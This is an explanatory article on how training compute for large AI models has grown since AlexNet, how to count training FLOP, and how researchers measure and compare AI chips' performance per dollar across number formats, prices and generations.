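# AI chip performance per dollar and the spread of training across many chips

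## AI chips, operations and the growth of training runs

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train one AI model. For the largest models, it has grown enormously since 2012 because chips now perform more operations per second per dollar and developers train each model on more chips at once. In 2018, OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, cited both causes and judged the use of more chips to be the larger one.

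AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 drew the field to deep learning, trained on two graphics processors in five to six days. In 2026 Microsoft pre-trained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips in 38 days, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* (pre-training is the first and usually the largest phase of training). AlexNet therefore took about 11 chip-days and MAI-Base-2 about 608,000. The difference in computation is even larger, because each GB200 is far faster than the processors AlexNet used.

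### What an AI chip does

An AI accelerator ("chip" for short) is a processor specialized for doing a lot of simple arithmetic in parallel. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as the leading examples. (Epoch AI is a nonprofit institute that keeps public databases on AI hardware and training runs.) Nearly all of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication because of how neural networks work.

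A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list, in which every number is a weighted sum of the input numbers. The weights are the model's parameters, which training adjusts. A layer's weights form a matrix with one row per output, and multiplying that matrix by the input list gives the layer's outputs. When the network processes many input lists together, the lists form the columns of a second matrix, and the layer multiplies the two matrices. Between these multiplications, the network applies simple functions to each number separately, which takes little computation by comparison.

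A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored in floating point, the computer's version of scientific notation. In a weighted sum, each weight takes two FLOP: one to multiply it by its input and one to add the result to the running total. FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. An Nvidia H100 performs up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in a 16-bit format. Nvidia's specification sheet lists twice that speed, but the larger figure holds only for matrices with a regular pattern of zeros, according to *All About Rooflines* in *How To Scale Your Model*, a 2025 online textbook by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

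The model's numbers are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory beside the processor, and the chip has to fetch them before it can compute with them. Fetching is often the bottleneck. An H100 reads 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second and can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A weight in a 16-bit format takes up two bytes and is used in two operations for each token (a word or part of a word, the unit of text that language models process). If the chip processed one token at a time, it would do one operation per byte, and its arithmetic units would be idle about 299/300 of the time. If it processes 300 tokens together, it can use each weight for all 300 after fetching it once, so the arithmetic takes about as long as the fetching.

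Large matrices help for a related reason. When the sides of two square matrices double, multiplying them takes eight times the arithmetic but involves only four times the data. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* calls this property extremely unusual and cites it as a large part of why AI developers favor designs that consist mostly of matrix multiplication.

The number format sets how many bits store each number: 32 in FP32, 16 in FP16, 8 in FP8 and 4 in FP4. Using fewer bits makes numbers less precise but saves memory, and halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. According to Epoch AI, common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little room to go further. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which presents Epoch AI's database of training runs, does not adjust its FLOP counts for format, so an 8-bit multiplication counts as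 much as a 32-bit one.

A chip's peak performance is the FLOP/s it would reach if its arithmetic units were always busy. Its achieved performance is the FLOP/s it reaches on a real program. On an H100, achieved performance is usually at most 80 to 85% of the peak, and it is lower over a whole training run.

### One training step

A training run repeats the same short procedure many times. In a language model, the procedure begins with the forward pass, in which the chips process a batch of text through the layers in order and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. A single number, the loss, is higher when the model assigned less probability to the tokens that actually came next.

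The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient for every parameter, meaning how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. This requires the intermediate results of the forward pass, which take up a lot of memory. How To Scale Your Model puts them at 84 terabytes for a model with 64 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, and a batch of 4 million tokens. Developers therefore often keep only some of the results and recompute the rest when the backward pass reaches them.

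If the run uses several replicas (complete copies of the model), each replica has by now processed its own part of the batch and holds its own gradients. The chips add these gradients over the network in an all-reduce, which gives every replica the same total. The chips then update the model by moving each parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Since every replica starts from the same parameters and applies the same total, the copies remain identical, and the next batch can begin.

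When a model fits on one chip, training it on many chips adds only the exchange of gradients to each step. The difficulty of using many chips begins with this exchange, because no replica of the model can finish its update until the gradients from all the others have arrived.

### Six operations per parameter per token

A short calculation based on this procedure gives the amount of computation in a training run. It starts with one token passing through one layer with n weights.

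In the forward pass each weight multiplies one input and adds the product to a sum, which makes 2n FLOP. The backward pass has two jobs. It must find the gradient with respect to the layer's inputs, because the layer before it needs that result to continue the calculation, and this is another matrix multiplication with the same weights: 2n FLOP. It must also find the gradient of the weights themselves. For each weight that means multiplying an input by the gradient of an output and adding the product to a total that runs over all the tokens, again 2n FLOP. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth-observation data, sets out the same three parts. They add up to 6n per token, and summing over all layers and all tokens gives

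C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. EleutherAI, an open research group, credits the rule to papers on scaling laws from OpenAI and DeepMind. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reached its compute figures by the same reckoning: an addition and a multiplication per parameter per token, times three to cover the backward pass.

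Microsoft AI (2026), for example, reports pre-training MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens. The model is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. Lockwood's online notes list a trillion parameters in total, with 35 billion active for each token. Only the active parameters are used in the arithmetic, so the rule gives 6 × 35 × 10⁹ × 30 × 10¹² = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the full trillion would give 1.8 × 10²⁶, almost 29 times too much, which is an easy mistake to make now that so many large models are mixtures of experts.

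The rule also leaves out attention, the part of a language model that compares each token with the others in the same text. Attention multiplies tokens by tokens without using weights, so the work it requires grows with the length of the text. In a typical design, the ratio of omitted work to counted work is the length of the text in tokens divided by eight times the width of the model. At a width of 8,192, the omitted work is an eighth of the counted work for a text of 8,192 tokens and equals it at about 65,000 tokens. *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for writing code, counts half as much work for attention, because a model that predicts the next token compares each token only with those before it. For pre-training on texts of ordinary length, the error is small compared with the other uncertainties in estimating a run. The rule also excludes work that the chips repeat to save memory, since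 6ND counts only the arithmetic that the model requires.

### OpenAI's count of 2018

Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute* in May 2018, and researchers still compare later estimates of the growth of training compute with it. OpenAI counted the operations used to train a single model, rather than the speed of one chip or the size of the biggest data center, because it thought this number was the most likely to track how powerful the best models are.

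OpenAI counted training operations in two ways. When a paper described its network in enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilization, usually 33%. It gave the results in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

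AlexNet's training compute can be estimated either from GPU time or by counting operations. Two GPUs with a peak of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s each, running for 5.5 days at 33% utilization, perform about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. The operation count is the product of 1.2 million images, 90 passes over them, 0.75 billion multiply-add pairs per image, two operations per pair, and a factor of three for the forward and backward passes. OpenAI calculated 0.0054 petaflop/s-days this way. The two methods agreed less closely for Neural Architecture Search, a system that trained 12,800 small networks to find a good design, giving 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, which is enough for a trend that covers more than five orders of magnitude.

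Training compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 Go-playing program. It doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about tenfold a year. OpenAI later added data going back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years before 2012, close to Moore's law, the long-run rate at which chips gain transistors.

Custom hardware that performs more operations per second for a given price accounted for part of the modern trend. OpenAI judged that parallelism mattered more: researchers kept working out how to train on more chips at once, and their employers accepted the cost. Its history of the period supports this. Before 2012, few researchers used GPUs for machine learning. From 2012 to 2014, most results came from 1 to 8 GPUs rated at 1 to 2 trillion FLOP/s each. From 2014 to 2016, the large runs used 10 to 100 GPUs rated at 5 to 10 trillion FLOP/s each,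 so the number of chips grew faster than the speed of each. Diminishing returns from spreading the data over more chips then limited growth. In 2016 and 2017, much larger batches, methods that train many networks side by side, Google's TPUs and faster links between chips raised that limit, at least for some applications.

OpenAI estimated that the hardware used for the largest training runs of 2018 cost less than ten million dollars to buy. It expected that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and physics would limit their efficiency, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would stop soon.

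### Growth since 2018

Training compute has continued to grow, but more slowly. If it had kept doubling every 3.4 months from AlexNet onward, the largest training run of September 2026 would have used about 4 × 10³² FLOP. The highest estimate for any model so far is 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Our World in Data reports for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from that month. That is about two billion times AlexNet's compute, or a doubling about every five and a half months.

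The 3.4-month figure may have been too fast even for its own period. It was based on 15 systems, and the last, AlphaGo Zero, was unusual because most of its compute went into playing simulated games to produce training data. In 2024, Epoch AI left AlphaGo Zero out of its main estimate for the largest models, because including it makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) studied 123 systems and found that compute doubled about every 6 months between 2010 and 2022. They also saw signs of a separate group of very large models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute doubled about every 10 months. They argued that OpenAI had fitted a single line through two trends, but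 they had fewer than twenty of the very large models and were not confident of the division.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and rising roughly 10,000-fold in all. Elsewhere Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times a year. Epoch AI ran a simple test of the rate in 2024. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, growth of 4 to 5 times a year predicts a largest model of 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released that month, is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, within the predicted range.

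Growth in the most recent years is less certain. From GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, record training compute rose about 3,100-fold in a little over six years, or only 3.6 times a year. Comparing two models is cruder than Epoch AI's fit to the five largest at each date, because a modest error in either model's figure would shift the result. Such errors are likely. About half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. Where figures exist, the 90% range runs from a factor of 3 either way for the best-documented models to a factor of 31 for the most speculative. "About 5 times a year" is a fair summary of the period since 2020, but the data could not yet show whether growth has slowed in the last year or two.

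Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, which explains only a small part of a fivefold yearly increase in training compute. The rest has to come from larger budgets, which pay for more chips and longer runs.

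## How to measure operations per second per dollar

Price-performance is a chip's peak operations per second divided by its price. An H100 that performs 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in a 16-bit format and costs $26,000 provides 3.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. The result depends on which speed and which price are used. Anyone measuring progress over several years must also adjust for inflation and decide how much weight to give each chip. Researchers have made these choices differently, which is one reason their estimates of annual growth vary, with most between about 30 and 50%.

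### Choosing the number format

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), an H100 is about 15 times as fast in 16 bits as in FP32, and about 30 times as fast in 8 bits. At a price of $26,000, the chip therefore provides 2.5 × 10⁹ operations per second per dollar in FP32 and 7.6 × 10¹⁰ in 8 bits. The gap is wider than the difference in bit length alone would produce, because the shorter formats run on tensor cores (circuits built for multiplying matrices), while the FP32 figure is for the chip's ordinary cores.

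The number format can change which chip has the best price-performance. In 2023, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a consumer graphics card, had the best price-performance in FP32. In 4-bit integers, Nvidia's RTX 4090 delivered about ten times as many operations per dollar.

For a planned training run, the right format is the one in which the run will do most of its arithmetic. Comparing many chips requires a common unit, and one option is bit-operations per second:

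B = peak operations per second × bits in the number format.

An H100 performs 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16 bits and twice as many in 8 bits. Multiplying operations per second by the number of bits gives B = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ in both formats. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, so B usually doesn't depend on the format. US export controls on AI chips use the same measure, called Total Processing Performance. If a chip's value differs between formats, the highest one applies.

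When a developer moves a training run from 16 bits to 8, the same chip performs twice as many operations per dollar, but its bit-operations per dollar do not change. Bit-operations are therefore better for judging progress in hardware than for budgeting a run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database uses plain 8-bit operations instead, because Epoch AI understands that major labs now widely use 8-bit formats for training.

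### Peak speed and measured speed

Nearly all published comparisons use peak speed, because manufacturers state it for every chip. Nvidia also quotes a doubled peak speed for sparse matrices (those with a regular pattern of zeros). It introduced this feature in 2020, so counting it doubles the speed of newer chips only, which raises the measured growth rate. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that 16-bit performance per dollar grew 40.8% a year without sparsity and 49.7% with it.

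Epoch AI estimated that machine-learning training typically uses 20 to 70% of a chip's peak performance, which would leave a $26,000 H100 with 0.8 to 2.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar at 16-bit precision. Utilization affects the growth rate if it changes from one generation of chips to the next, and there are reasons to think it does. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that a dollar bought only 7.8% more memory bandwidth and 9.0% more memory capacity each year, so programs that spend much of their time waiting for memory have gained far less than the peak figures suggest. Nvidia's peak figures also assume a boosted clock speed that the chip can hold only for a limited time before it overheats.

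### Choosing the price

Nvidia does not usually announce an official price for its top data-center chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues used launch prices, and had to drop about a third of their GPUs from the per-dollar analysis because they could not find launch prices for them.

Epoch AI estimates what buyers paid, using company accounts, press reports and analysts' figures. The H100 is the best-documented case. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100 and the similar H200) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's breakdown of Nvidia's revenue implies about $126 billion, or roughly $30,000 each. So the average price is uncertain by about a fifth even for this chip.

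The table gives Epoch AI's ranges. The GB200 and GB300 are modules that combine Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 and B300 GPUs with a conventional processor. Their prices are per GPU. The H20 is a slower version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export controls.

| Chip | Estimated purchase price | Estimated production cost |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 | |
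| H100/H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | |
| H100/H200, 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | |
| H100/H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | |
| H20, 2025 | $10,000–13,000 | |
| GB200 | $33,000–42,000 | $5,700–7,300 (B200) |
| GB300 | $38,000–49,000 | |
| TPU v5p | $5,000–7,600 | $2,300–2,900 |
| TPU v6e | $3,400–5,000 | $1,600–1,900 |
| TPU v7 | $9,800–14,700 | $4,600–5,500 |
| Trainium2 | about $4,000 | |

Launch prices are useful for comparing chip generations at the same stage, while current transaction prices are better for estimating what a budget will buy. The H100's launch price was $34,000, according to Epoch AI, so a buyer who paid $26,000 in 2025 got 31% more performance per dollar from the same chip. Production cost excludes the seller's profit and comes closest to measuring the technology alone. Using production cost instead of selling price makes the B200's performance per dollar look almost six times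 better.

The result also depends on whether the price covers the chip or the whole server. Nvidia launched its eight-GPU A100 server at $199,000, or about $25,000 per GPU, while an A100 bought separately cost $10,000 to $15,000. Either price can be reasonable if every chip in the comparison is priced the same way. This measure excludes rental and running costs, which are part of the cost of a training run.

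### Inflation and weights

Adjusting for inflation makes progress look faster, because the dollars that bought older chips were worth more. In Epoch AI's 2026 analysis, the growth rate is 49% a year in constant dollars and 45% in nominal dollars. An H100 bought in early 2023 scores 0.80 in the analysis, and the same chip scores 1.00 at the end of 2025. The fall in price from $30,000 to $26,000 accounts for about two thirds of the difference, and inflation accounts for the rest.

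No price index exists for AI hardware and services as a whole. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* adjusts for inflation using consumer prices, reasoning that they show what else the money could have bought. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate used a producer price index for the data industry instead, and Del Sozzo and colleagues did not adjust for inflation. Over a few years, the inflation adjustment affects the result much less than the choice of number format.

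Weighting decides whether an average describes the chips on the market or the chips that people buy. A fit through a list of models gives a rarely used chip the same influence as the H100. Epoch AI's 2026 analysis instead weights chips by sales:

P(Q) = Σ (Bᵢ × uᵢ) / Σ (pᵢ × uᵢ),

where Bᵢ is the bit-operations per second of chip i, pᵢ its price and uᵢ the number sold in quarter Q. The top line adds up the computing power sold in the quarter, and the bottom line adds up the money spent on it. The result equals the average of each chip's own price-performance, weighted by its share of spending.

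In the last quarter of 2025, for example, Epoch AI's table lists five chips separately, with scores of 1.00 (H100), 1.76 (GB200), 2.33 (GB300), 4.38 (Trainium2) and 5.88 (TPU v6e). Their simple average is 3.07. But buyers spent $47.5 billion of the $51.1 billion on the GB200 and GB300, so the average weighted by spending is 2.31.

A weighted average can also change when no chip has improved. In the first quarter of 2025, Chinese buyers spent $4.4 billion on the H20, which had a third of the H100's price-performance. Without the H20, that quarter's average would have been 1.75 instead of 1.60. Part of the average's later rise therefore came from export policy, as H20 sales disappeared during 2025.

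### Published growth rates

Epoch AI's first study, in 2022, combined two datasets into a list of 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. FP32 performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72), or grew about 33% a year. For the 26 GPUs that researchers had used in notable machine-learning work, it doubled every 2.07 years. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, and Epoch AI suspected that the faster one partly reflected labs choosing better GPUs over time. For the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month, the doubling time was longer, at 2.95 years.

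The study also collected earlier estimates, which show how much the result depends on number format. In a 2019 analysis by Bergal, GPU performance per dollar doubled every 4.4 years in FP32, every 3.0 years in FP16, and every 1.8 years in FP16 when the chip combined each multiplication and addition into one step. Epoch AI doubted the fastest rate because it was based on nine data points.

Epoch AI's 2023 update examined 47 machine-learning chips and a much larger set of general GPUs. FP32 performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for the machine-learning GPUs and every 2.5 years for the general ones. Google did not sell TPUs at the time, so Epoch AI estimated their cost from cloud rents, assuming that 40% of the rent was profit. To make the figures comparable, it spread the purchase prices of other chips over two years. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman,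 October 2024) gave Epoch AI's next estimate, which covered leading data-center hardware and priced each GPU at one-eighth of a complete eight-GPU server.

Del Sozzo and colleagues limited their 2026 study to 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They fitted an exponential curve, Y = αe^(βt), to each measure, which gives an annual growth rate of e^β − 1 and a doubling time of ln 2 / β. Performance per dollar grew 40.8% a year in FP16 and 31.3% in FP32. Performance per chip grew faster, by 62.3% a year in FP16 and 51.4% in FP32, but launch prices rose 14.8% a year and offset part of the gain.

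Epoch AI's 2026 analysis covers the shortest period and a wider range of manufacturers. Its 24 chips include TPUs, Amazon's Trainium2 and Huawei's Ascend chips. It weights the chips by spending in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. The 49% growth rate has a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

| Study | Chips | Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
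| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | FP32 | 33% | 2.46 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 GPUs used in machine learning | FP32 | 40% | 2.07 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Machine-learning GPUs | FP32 | 39% | 2.1 years |
| Rahman, 2024 | Leading data-center GPUs | FP32 and FP16 | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data-center GPUs, 2007–2025 | FP32 | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data-center GPUs, 2007–2025 | FP16 | 41% | 2.0 years |
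| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 chips weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | Bit-operations | 49% | 1.7 years |

Most FP32 results covering fifteen years or more show growth of 30 to 40% a year, even though their samples are quite different.

Estimates of FP16 growth differ because they treat tensor cores differently. Del Sozzo and colleagues used the speed of the ordinary cores for older GPUs and switched to the tensor cores once Nvidia had added them, so their trend includes the jump between the two. They justify this by arguing that both kinds of core compete for space on the same chip. Epoch AI kept the two series separate and found that 16-bit speed per chip grew 36% a year, compared with 62% in the pooled data. Pooling is better for measuring what buyers of AI chips gained, since those buyers did move to tensor cores, but it includes a one-time change in the growth rate.

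The 49% figure is less certain than its interval suggests, because the improvement was uneven. Price-performance grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, while most of the money went to the H100. It then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Chips bought in 2025 averaged 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. With one such change in twelve quarters, the slope of a fitted line depends heavily on where the period starts and ends. The average rose 2.5-fold between the first and last quarters, from 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. Over two and three-quarter years, that is about 40% a year. The fitted line is steeper because the series was flat at the start and leveled off again at the end.

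### Why Huang's law gives a higher rate

"Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, is the claim that GPU performance grows much faster than Moore's law predicts. An early version put the gain at 25-fold in five years, or 90% a year. In 2024, Nvidia presented a newer version, claiming a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, which Del Sozzo and colleagues convert to 138% a year. Nvidia compared the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion FLOP/s, with the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion.

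Most of the difference from the other growth rates arises because the P100's speed is in FP16 and the B200's is in FP4 with sparsity. Removing sparsity halves the gain, from about 1,050-fold to 530-fold. Converting the B200's speed from FP4 to FP16 divides the gain by about four, to 130-fold, or 84% a year. Huang's law also excludes price. The P100 cost $5,700 at launch and a B200 about $37,000, so the gain per dollar is about 20-fold, or 46% a year. That is close to the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for FP16.

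The law describes reasonably well how Nvidia's highest advertised speed has grown, but it is a misleading measure of price-performance. It is also a poor guide to later progress, because number formats cannot keep shrinking from 4 bits as they did from 16.

### A worked comparison of six chips

The next table compares price-performance calculated from 8-bit speeds and purchase prices with the results in Epoch AI's 2026 analysis. The speeds come from Epoch AI's sales data, which rate each chip relative to an H100. For example, a GB300 is 2.53 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit operations and costs $43,000/$26,000 = 1.65 times as much, so its price-performance is 2.53/1.65 = 1.5 times the H100's.

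| Chip | 8-bit speed (H100 = 1) | Price | Speed per dollar (H100 = 1) | Epoch AI's 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | $26,000 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| H20 | 0.15 | $12,000 | 0.3 | 0.32 |
| GB200 | 2.53 | $37,000 | 1.8 | 1.76 |
| GB300 | 2.53 | $43,000 | 1.5 | 2.33 |
| Trainium2 | 0.67 | $4,000 | 4.4 | 4.38 |
| TPU v6e | 0.93 | $4,100 | 5.9 | 5.88 |

The calculation reproduces every figure except the GB300's, which differs because of the number format. Trainium2 and TPU v6e are slower than an H100 but provide 4 to 6 times as much performance per dollar. This advantage comes entirely from their prices, which don't measure the same thing as Nvidia's.

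Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to make them. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, at about 75%, so customers pay around four times what a chip costs to make. Google designs TPUs for its own use and buys them through Broadcom, which handles the physical design and arranges production. Broadcom's margin is probably about 60%, so Google pays about $2,500 for a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000. The $4,100 for a TPU v6e is what Google pays Broadcom and includes no profit for Google. The $4,000 for Amazon's Trainium2 likewise includes no profit for Amazon, whose outside design partners reportedly earn less than Broadcom does.

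If Google resold the TPU v6e at a 75% margin, the chip would cost $16,400 and offer about 1.5 times the H100's performance per dollar. With the same margin, Trainium2 would cost $16,000 and offer 1.1 times the H100's performance per dollar. Comparing chips by production cost also narrows the TPU's lead. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make and a TPU v6e about $1,750. At those costs, the TPU provides about a third more performance per dollar than the B200, compared with more than three times as much at the prices in the table.

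Google and Amazon do pay these low prices for computing power once they have covered the cost of designing the chips, but outside customers pay more. Google has only recently begun to sell TPUs directly, and Epoch AI's 2026 figures do not yet include those sales.

Because of export controls, Chinese buyers of the H20 got a third as much performance per dollar as buyers of the H100. How far the H20 trails other chips depends on the price estimates. Epoch AI's figures imply that a GB300 provides 7.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H20, whereas Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that a B300 provides 5.16 times as much.

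### Which format the GB300 figure uses

Bit-operations are a neutral measure only if a chip's speed doubles whenever the number of bits halves. The B300 breaks this rule. Del Sozzo and colleagues list it at about 14,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP4 and 4,500 trillion in FP8, a ratio of 3.1 instead of 2. In trillions of bit-operations per second, that gives:

FP4: 14,000 × 4 = 56,000

FP8: 4,500 × 8 = 36,000

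The B300 therefore scores 56% higher if FP4 counts.

Epoch AI must have used FP4 rather than FP8 for the GB300, which it scores at 2.33 times the H100's bit-operations per second per dollar. Nvidia rates each GPU in a GB300 about 10% faster than a separate B300, which gives 61,600 trillion bit-operations per second in FP4 and 39,600 trillion in FP8. Dividing these by $43,000, and then by the H100's 6.1 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar, gives 2.35 for FP4 and 1.51 for FP8. Epoch AI also says that a GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of a P100. The P100 performs 19 × 16 = 304 trillion bit-operations per second, so the GB300 is 203 times as fast in FP4 but only 130 times as fast in FP8. Using FP4 is consistent with the export-control definition, which takes a chip's highest value.

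The choice of number format for the GB300 has a large effect on the overall trend, because the chip took 53% of the spending in the last quarter of 2025. With the GB300 counted in FP8, the same fit to Epoch AI's quarterly table gives growth of about 40% a year instead of 49%, and growth between the first and last quarters falls from 40% to about 30%. Counted this way, the GB300 also offers less performance per dollar than the GB200 it replaced, because buyers paid a higher price for more memory and faster FP4 but got the same 8-bit speed.

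A fair estimate of the improvement since 2023 is 49% for a developer who can train in FP4 and 40% for one who trains in 8 bits. The lower figure matches the long-run FP16 trend, so these three years are only weak evidence that price-performance is improving faster than before.

### Common errors

Three mistakes account for many of the exaggerated comparisons between chips.

- Mixing number formats. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips puts the H100 at seventeen times the P100's computation per dollar. That figure matches the H100's 8-bit speed set against the P100's 16-bit speed. With 16 bits for both, the gain is about nine times. Calculating bit-operations as well is a quick check, because a large gap between the two results usually means that the formats differ.

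- Counting sparsity. The H100's 16-bit speed with sparsity is the same number as its 8-bit speed without it, 1,979 trillion operations per second, so the two are easy to confuse. Anyone who takes the sparse figure and multiplies it by 16 gets twice the correct number of bit-operations. If a chip appears to be exactly twice as fast as another source states, sparsity is the likely reason.

- Comparing one chip's list price with another's cost. At the H100's launch price of $34,000, a TPU v6e at $4,100 appears to offer 7.7 times as much performance per dollar. The 2025 transaction price reduces this to 5.9, and adding a designer's margin to the TPU reduces it to about 1.5. A server price on one side and a bare-chip price on the other distorts the result in the same way.

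## What made each chip faster for its price

From the P100 of 2016 to the B200 of 2024, the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's leading data-center chip rose 106-fold. (Nvidia's comparison shows a 130-fold gain because it uses a slower version of the P100 and a faster version of the B200.) The price rose about 6.5-fold, so a dollar bought roughly 16 times as much speed.

The table uses Nvidia's published specifications to show what changed. A die is a single piece of silicon. Speeds are in trillions of FLOP/s for dense matrices. The A100 is the version with 80 gigabytes of memory.

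| | P100 (2016) | V100 (2017) | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Transistors (billions) | 15.3 | 21.1 | 54.2 | 80 | 208 |
| Area of each die (mm²) | 610 | 815 | 826 | 814 | about 800 |
| Power (watts) | 300 | 300 | 400 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 0.73 | 0.90 | 2.04 | 3.35 | 8 |
| 16-bit speed | 21.2 | 125 | 312 | 989 | 2,250 |
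| FP8 speed | – | – | – | 1,979 | 4,500 |
| FP4 speed | – | – | – | – | 9,000 |

### Dividing a gain into its causes

A chip's speed equals its number of transistors times its speed per transistor, so the gain in speed between two chips is the product of the gains in these two factors. From the H100 to the B200, for example, the number of transistors rose by a factor of 208/80 = 2.6 and 16-bit speed by a factor of 2,250/989 = 2.3. Speed per transistor therefore fell slightly, to 2.3/2.6 = 0.88 of its H100 level.

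| Step | 16-bit speed | Transistors | Speed per transistor | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to V100 | 5.9× | 1.4× | 4.3× | 1.0× |
| V100 to A100 | 2.5× | 2.6× | 0.97× | 1.3× |
| A100 to H100 | 3.2× | 1.5× | 2.1× | 1.8× |
| H100 to B200 | 2.3× | 2.6× | 0.88× | 1.4× |
| P100 to B200 | 106× | 13.6× | 7.8× | 3.3× |

The B200 has 13.6 times as many transistors as the P100 because it has two dies instead of one, each die is about a third larger, and each square millimeter holds about five times as many transistors.

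Nvidia built the B200 from two dies because it could not make a single die much larger. Lithography machines can print only a limited area through a mask, and every die since the V100 has come close to that limit. The B200's dies exchange data over a fast direct connection and work as one GPU. Nvidia's K80, from 2014, also had two dies on one board, but a relatively slow switch joined them, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out. A second die improves speed per chip more than speed per dollar, because the buyer pays for twice the silicon. Denser transistors and better use of each transistor do more to improve speed per dollar.

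The same gain can also be split into 3.3 times the power and 32 times the speed per watt, so power should not be multiplied in as a fourth factor. Extra power lets more transistors switch, and switch more often. The H100's clock is 30% faster than the A100's, and the chip draws 75% more power. Such large increases in power are recent. Nvidia's *Inside Pascal* (2016) lists 235 watts for the K40 and 250 for the M40, the P100's two predecessors, and the V100 still drew 300. Across Nvidia's data-center range since 2007, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that power doubled only about every 15 years.

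The B200 in FP4 is 425 times as fast as the P100 in FP16, the shortest format the P100 accelerated. That gain is 13.6 (transistors) × 7.8 (speed per transistor) × 4 (fewer bits). On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add, transistors account for 43% of the gain, speed per transistor for 34% and fewer bits for 23%. The gain in speed per transistor also includes the effects of changes in clock speed and in the transistors used for caches and memory controllers, but most of it comes from tensor cores.

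### How a tensor core works

In each clock cycle, an ordinary GPU core multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, which counts as two FLOP. Each P100 core can do two of these multiply-adds at once on 16-bit numbers. The chip has 3,584 cores and runs at 1.48 billion cycles per second, so its peak is 3,584 × 2 × 2 × 1.48 × 10⁹ = 2.12 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which matches the 21.2 trillion on Nvidia's datasheet.

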